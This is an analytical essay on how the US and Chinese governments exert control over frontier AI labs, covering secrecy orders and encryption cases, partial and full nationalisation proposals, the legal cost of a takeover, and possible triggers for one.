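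OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 5 December with their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which announced no pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The labs therefore did part of what the NSA reportedly wanted. They had their own reasons to, since publishing a way to break common encryption would endanger their customers. But neither could treat the request as an ordinary one, because OpenAI has military contracts to protect, and Anthropic was still fighting one designation and had lost two models for weeks under the Commerce Department's order in June. Neither announced a pause, which is some evidence that a large lab can still refuse part of a request.

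It is unclear whether a pause would make Americans safer. If Chinese researchers found the same weaknesses, the United States would have lost time it could have spent replacing vulnerable encryption. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few labs. The NSA would probably worry about such findings even if China were not a rival, since any hostile state or criminal group could use them.

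### Secrecy orders and the encryption cases

No statute clearly lets the NSA stop private researchers from studying encryption. The closest is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, under which the Patent Office shows sensitive patent applications to defence agencies. If an agency finds that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The inventor can claim compensation. An order lasts a year but can be renewed, and breaking it is punishable by up to two years in prison. More than 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

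The Act applies only when someone files a patent application. If OpenAI finds a flaw in an encryption method and never applies for a patent, the Patent Office has nothing to keep secret. The government can also classify research that it pays for or controls, but that power would not cover work a lab did with its own money and staff.

Even where the Act applies, public protest has sometimes led the government to withdraw an order. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device he had tried to patent. The university objected, and the order was withdrawn within two months. The NSA then turned to persuasion. In 1981 a panel of academics recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. Davida was on the panel and dissented, but many researchers cooperated. The 2026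 request is more like that arrangement than a secrecy order, though it went further by asking the labs to stop the research itself.

In the 1990s the government used export controls instead. It treated encryption software as a weapon, so anyone who put the code on the internet needed a licence. The State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook with encryption code printed in it, but not a disk with the same code. Karn sued and lost in 1996.

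Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had more success. He wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. The case ended in 2003 without a final decision on whether the rules were constitutional. The ruling in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech still stands, but the court did not decide whether the government may require a licence.

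A mathematical paper has a stronger claim to protection than software, because its only use is to inform readers. The best precedent for stopping one is from 1979, when a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The judge relied on a law that restricts nuclear weapons information no matter who produces it. Congress has passed no such law for cryptography. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

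Export law's exemption for public information now also covers unpublished research that scientists intend to share, unless they have accepted limits on publication for national security reasons. A lab that agreed to keep its cryptography results secret at the NSA's request might lose that exemption. It could then need a licence to discuss the results with its own foreign staff, so agreeing to secrecy voluntarily could make the work easier for the government to control by law.

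## Nationalisation, full and partial

Nationalisation is the transfer of a company's ownership to the state. Neither the United States nor China has nationalised a frontier lab, but both governments already make some decisions that a lab's owners would otherwise make. One party can own a company, with a claim to its profits and the right to sell it, while another controls what it does.

### Four kinds of control

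The Cairo Review argues that the real dispute over frontier labs concerns four powers more than formal ownership:

- *Custody:* holding the model weights, and so being able to copy, move or delete them.
- *Release:* deciding when people outside the lab may use a model.
- *Access:* deciding who may use it, and for what.
- *Final decision:* prevailing when the company and the government disagree.

Any industry has rough equivalents. For a railway, custody means holding the tracks and trains, and release means deciding which services run.

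| Case | Owner | Custody | Release | Access | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railways, 1917–1920 | Shareholders | Government | Government | Government | Government |
| US nuclear materials from 1946 | Government | Contractors, at government plants | Government | Government | Government |
| Defence contractor today | Shareholders | Company, under security rules | Mostly government | Mostly government | Government on the product, company on whether to bid |
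| US frontier lab today | Investors | Lab and its cloud providers | Lab, with some government pressure | Lab, within export rules | Usually the lab |

After the United States entered the First World War in 1917, competing railway companies failed to coordinate, and loaded freight wagons piled up on the way to the Atlantic ports. President Woodrow Wilson took over the railways on 28 December, under a 1916 law that let him seize transport systems in wartime. The government pooled the wagons, cut duplicate passenger trains and ran the lines as one system. Shareholders kept their property, and each company was guaranteed its average operating income for the three years to June 1917. The government lost more than $1 billion on the arrangement and returned the railways on 1 March 1920.

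The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a new civilian commission the sole owner of the country's plutonium and enriched uranium, and of nearly all the plants that could make them. Contractors such as General Electric ran the plants. Taking ownership cost the government little because it had already paid for the wartime bomb project, whereas private investors have paid for the frontier AI labs. Congress let companies own reactors from 1954 and nuclear fuel from 1964.

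A defence contractor such as Lockheed Martin belongs to its shareholders, but the government decides which countries may buy its fighter jets and how it must guard secret designs. A frontier lab keeps more control because most of its customers are civilians. In 2026 the Commerce Department could stop Anthropic from offering Fable 5, yet the Pentagon could not make the company drop two limits on military use.

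Labs also share custody of their models with the cloud companies whose data centres run them. The Cairo Review cites reports that Amazon's cloud business alerted officials to the problem with Fable 5's safeguards. A cloud company can therefore affect the release of a model it did not build.

### Soft nationalisation

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, forecast that Washington would take control of frontier labs step by step while leaving them in private hands. They called this soft nationalisation, and reasoned from three premises:

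1. Private American labs lead the field and will be among the first to build AI that transforms the economy and warfare.
2. Such AI will affect national security and the balance of power.
3. The US government gives top priority to military and technological superiority.

They concluded that the government would take more control wherever the labs' work affected national security. They doubted that it would buy the labs, because American politicians favour private competition, companies such as Google have built their plans around their models, and the state would struggle to acquire businesses worth trillions of dollars. They listed 13 kinds of lever the government could use, in four groups.

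| Group | Levers | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Oversight, direct management, joint projects | Voluntary testing, promises to hire auditors, and Pentagon contracts, but no official manages a lab |
| Operations | Limits on development, customers, uses and compute | An order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, a delay to GPT-5.6, and licences for chips abroad, but no general limit on training |
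| Security | Rules on staff, research, cybersecurity and containment | A brief ban on access for Anthropic's foreign staff, and a request to pause cryptography research |
| Finance | Shareholdings, profit rules and special taxes | A stake in Intel, but only talks about stakes in labs |

The forecast was right on its main point, that the labs would stay private while the government gained more influence over them. But that influence has grown less steadily than the essay's word "progressively" suggests. Trump revoked the Biden administration's reporting rules for large models, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. In March 2026 the Pentagon pushed Anthropic out of its supply chain, although the theory implies that it would draw a leading lab closer. The forecast also includes 13 kinds of lever, so almost any new measure would seem to confirm it.

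The Cairo Review's version is easier to test because it puts the steps in order. The government first gains visibility into the labs through tests and reports. It then requires labs to get permission for some releases, and later brings them into its operations through classified projects and priority access to chips and power. Washington has much of the visibility it wants, mostly through voluntary agreements, but has only occasionally imposed conditions on releases. The NSA's use of Mythos belongs to the last step, so the steps don't strictly follow this order.

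Cheng and Katzke may have given too much weight to law and cost. If officials came to believe that a lab was about to build superintelligence, obstacles that look large today might seem small, as they did to Wilson in 1917. They reply that even then the government would mainly want control over dangerous uses, and that owning the lab would add little. That is persuasive on security, but control alone doesn't give the public a share of the profits, which several supporters of nationalisation want.

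### Proposals for public ownership

Aschenbrenner's government project might not change who owns the companies. He imagines that a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and the labs and cloud companies would work under something like a defence contract. The state would gain custody of the model weights and have the final say, while investors would keep their shares. His argument depends much more on the rivalry with China than Sanders's and Ackerman's arguments do.

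Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies, mainly to share the wealth and give voters a say. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) sets out his June 2026 bill, under which the companies would pay a one-time 50 per cent tax in shares. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use those shares' votes to block harmful decisions. A 5 per cent annual payout from a $7 trillion fund would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

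According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), the tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue, including chip makers and data-centre owners as well as labs. The bill bars the fund from selling its shares and does not specify how the fund would finance its annual payout. Dividends are the obvious source, but a lab that loses money is unlikely to pay any.

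Nationalisation has divided people who usually agree. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* quotes Trump as saying that his and Sanders's economic ideas "aren't that far apart". Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that David Sacks warned against nationalisation while Trump was considering public stakes.

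Socialists also disagree. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) favours taking more than a half-share. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) objects that companies design AI to cheapen labour and that a new owner would not change this.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the state to take over the AI companies without paying for them. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column of 30 October, Ackerman (2026) points out that some lab researchers think AI could kill everyone. Outsiders cannot tell whether the labs are building AI that dangerous or exaggerating to attract investors, and Ackerman would take the labs out of private hands in either case. A follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman 2026), calls this a question of sovereignty and proposes using the Defense Production Act.

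The Act is poorly suited to nationalisation. Its power to requisition property lapsed long ago, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Ackerman also dislikes how closely AI companies work with the security agencies. Nationalisation could bring them closer still, unless someone outside those agencies ran the companies.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose nationalising the two companies if investors reject them. Investors have since bought Anthropic's shares eagerly, so the condition does not hold for that company. In June, their *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026) had recommended energy taxes and publicly built AI.

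Sitaraman and Pascal also propose publicly built AI. Public models would run alongside private ones, so the state would not have to buy out any company. A federal pilot already gives researchers computing power and data, but they consider it too small and not truly public. Public capacity would give the government full control of its own models and staff who could judge private ones. It would not by itself let officials stop a dangerous private release, and the regulation Sitaraman and Pascal also want is meant to foster competition and prevent abuses of power. A public lab at the frontier would be very expensive. A cheaper one could still serve public agencies but would probably lag behind the leading private labs.

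### The case against, and the replies

*Innovation.* Adam Thierer makes the broadest case against state ownership in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that markets show which ideas work by letting many companies try and fail. If the government owned part of the companies, officials would have to choose which ones to support. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter chose to run it, found the board so protective of the airlines that he helped dismantle it.

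The nuclear precedent partly supports Thierer, since Congress began opening the state's nuclear monopoly to private companies after eight years. But some of his opponents do not want the fastest possible progress. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and Aschenbrenner wants to stop the labs from cutting safety tests to beat one another.

In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) accepts that nationalised labs might produce safer AI but expects it to be slower and less capable. He was replying to the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, who had compared AI to nuclear technology. Khanna objects that a state can guard uranium but not code that has spread to millions of laptops. That is true of open-weight models, but a state could still guard closed weights. Khanna would limit the debate to the labs with the most powerful models, because the dangers hardly apply to a start-up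 that adds a chatbot to a delivery app.

In an R Street Institute article, Thierer also warns that officials with a stake in a lab could influence what its models tell people. The Trump administration has already used its special rights in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. Supporters of public ownership reply that this power now belongs to a few executives who don't answer to voters. Sanders's commission would answer to voters only indirectly, and a president who could dismiss its members might control votes in every large AI company.

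Keeping AI labs private does not stop the government from abusing its power over them. In the Anthropic case, Judge Lin found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism. But if the government owned half a lab, officials could pressure it in a board meeting, and there might be no public order for a court to strike down.

If the government takes an AI company's shares and servers, the researchers can still resign. Former OpenAI employees have already built a strong competitor, Anthropic. Strict vetting could also drive out many of the Chinese-born researchers on whom American labs rely. A partial remedy comes from the nuclear programme, in which the University of California ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for the government, so its scientists did not have to become civil servants. A similar arrangement might keep many AI researchers, though it could hardly match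 the shares they now receive.

Chinese leaders might take the nationalisation of OpenAI as proof that the US government was building a weapon, and respond in kind. Supporters of a takeover can answer that many in Beijing already see the labs as part of the American security establishment, and that a government that held the model weights could negotiate limits on them, which a private lab cannot do on a country's behalf. Such limits would help only if China could check that the United States was keeping to them.

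### What a takeover would cost

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, and courts usually base this on market value. Anthropic has had a market price since November, when it sold shares at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026). That implies about 18 billion shares. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that trading opened at $111.50, which briefly put the company's value above $2 trillion. By 3 December the price was about $120, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

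| Share price | Whole company | Half | 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (sale in November) | $1.5 trillion | $750 billion | $75 billion |
| $120 (3 December) | $2.2 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $110 billion |

The cost of buying the company rose by nearly $700 billion in two weeks. Buying OpenAI as well would add $1.25 trillion, the valuation it was last seeking from private investors according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). If the government borrowed the combined $3.4 trillion at 4.5 per cent, it would pay about $150 billion a year in interest.

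The total also depends on what one counts. Before the sale, *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) gave a valuation of $1.4 trillion, while *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (The Straits Times, 2026) gave one of up to $1.02 trillion for the same offering. The two figures may cover different classes of shares.

Several legal questions remain:

- *Authority.* No current statute clearly lets a president seize or buy out a lab. After the steel seizure case, Congress would probably have to pass one.
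- *Tax or taking.* The government owes nothing in return for a tax, which is what Sanders calls his 50 per cent levy. Shareholders would call it a taking. They could also argue that it is a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.
- *Temporary control.* In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government pay for losses it had caused while running a coal mine, although the owners had kept the title. A brief takeover of a lab could also require payment, but it is unclear how much. The railway formula, based on past operating income, would give OpenAI nothing because it runs at a loss.
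- *Copying.* The government could copy a lab's weights and leave the originals in place. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. But a lab could carry on much as before if the government kept its copy secret, so a court might award little.
- *Timing.* If officials banned a lab's best model and then bought the company, they would pay less. The owners would demand the price from before the ban.

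By contrast, the Commerce Department paid Anthropic nothing when it issued its order in June. This difference in cost is a strong reason to expect governments to prefer partial control.

### What might trigger a takeover

Sam Altman has said that nationalisation "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", Futurism reported. The Cairo Review also considers it an option for a crisis, and lists events that could push each government towards it. The last column of the table below compares these events with the public record.

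| Country | Possible trigger | Had it happened by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A model passes a widely recognised danger threshold | Partly, with Mythos's hacking ability |
| United States | Officials learn too late of a major training run or release | No known case |
| United States | The armed forces come to depend on frontier models | Partly, since some departments had six months to replace Claude |
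| United States | A Chinese breakthrough, a large gap in controls on compute abroad, or a threatening military use of AI | Partly, since Chinese companies rented many chips abroad |
| China | An indispensable lab resists state guidance | No known case |
| China | A model causes a serious safety or political incident | No known case |
| China | War or an acute crisis, for example over Taiwan | No |
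| China | An American lab passes a danger threshold while China relies on private labs with other interests | Arguably, with Mythos |
| China | Labs' compute or capital moves beyond Beijing's control | Partly, with overseas data centres and Manus |

Several triggers have partly occurred without leading to a takeover. Washington responded to the renting of chips abroad with a licensing rule, and Beijing responded to the sale of Manus by ordering Meta to undo it. This fits the prediction in the Cairo Review that both governments would try narrower measures first. In China, these might include tighter licensing, compulsory government access or direct instructions to a lab. The list of triggers is less useful for predicting when a takeover would happen, because it has no thresholds for how dangerous a model or how deep a dependence would have to be.

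American legislators have begun to consider nationalisation. The Cairo Review quotes a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. The Review treats the phrase as early contingency planning, not immediate policy.

### How each side reads the other

A breakthrough in either country could push the other's government towards taking over its own AI labs. The Cairo Review argues that the greatest danger is that each side interprets the other's partial measures as militarisation. It reports that Chinese analysts treat the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a lab's values override national security. They see other signs of this too, such as the former NSA director's seat on OpenAI's board. American analysts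 often conclude from China's state steering that its private labs are already effectively nationalised.

Both readings have some basis, since the NSA uses Mythos and China's armed forces use DeepSeek's models. But both also involve interpreting domestic measures as moves against a rival. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was mainly about contract terms, and China's registration of models grew out of censorship. A government that mistakes such measures for preparation for conflict may tighten control over its own labs, which worsens the security dilemma.

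Most of the evidence for this comes from analysts, and leaders may think differently. Despite their suspicion, the two governments announced an AI dialogue in September, after the Pentagon dispute and the June order. The Cairo Review proposes that they also agree to notify each other before the release of models with high cyber or biological risks. Notification could make a sudden American restriction look less like a military step. A foreign government would also hear about a private company's model before most of the company's customers did.
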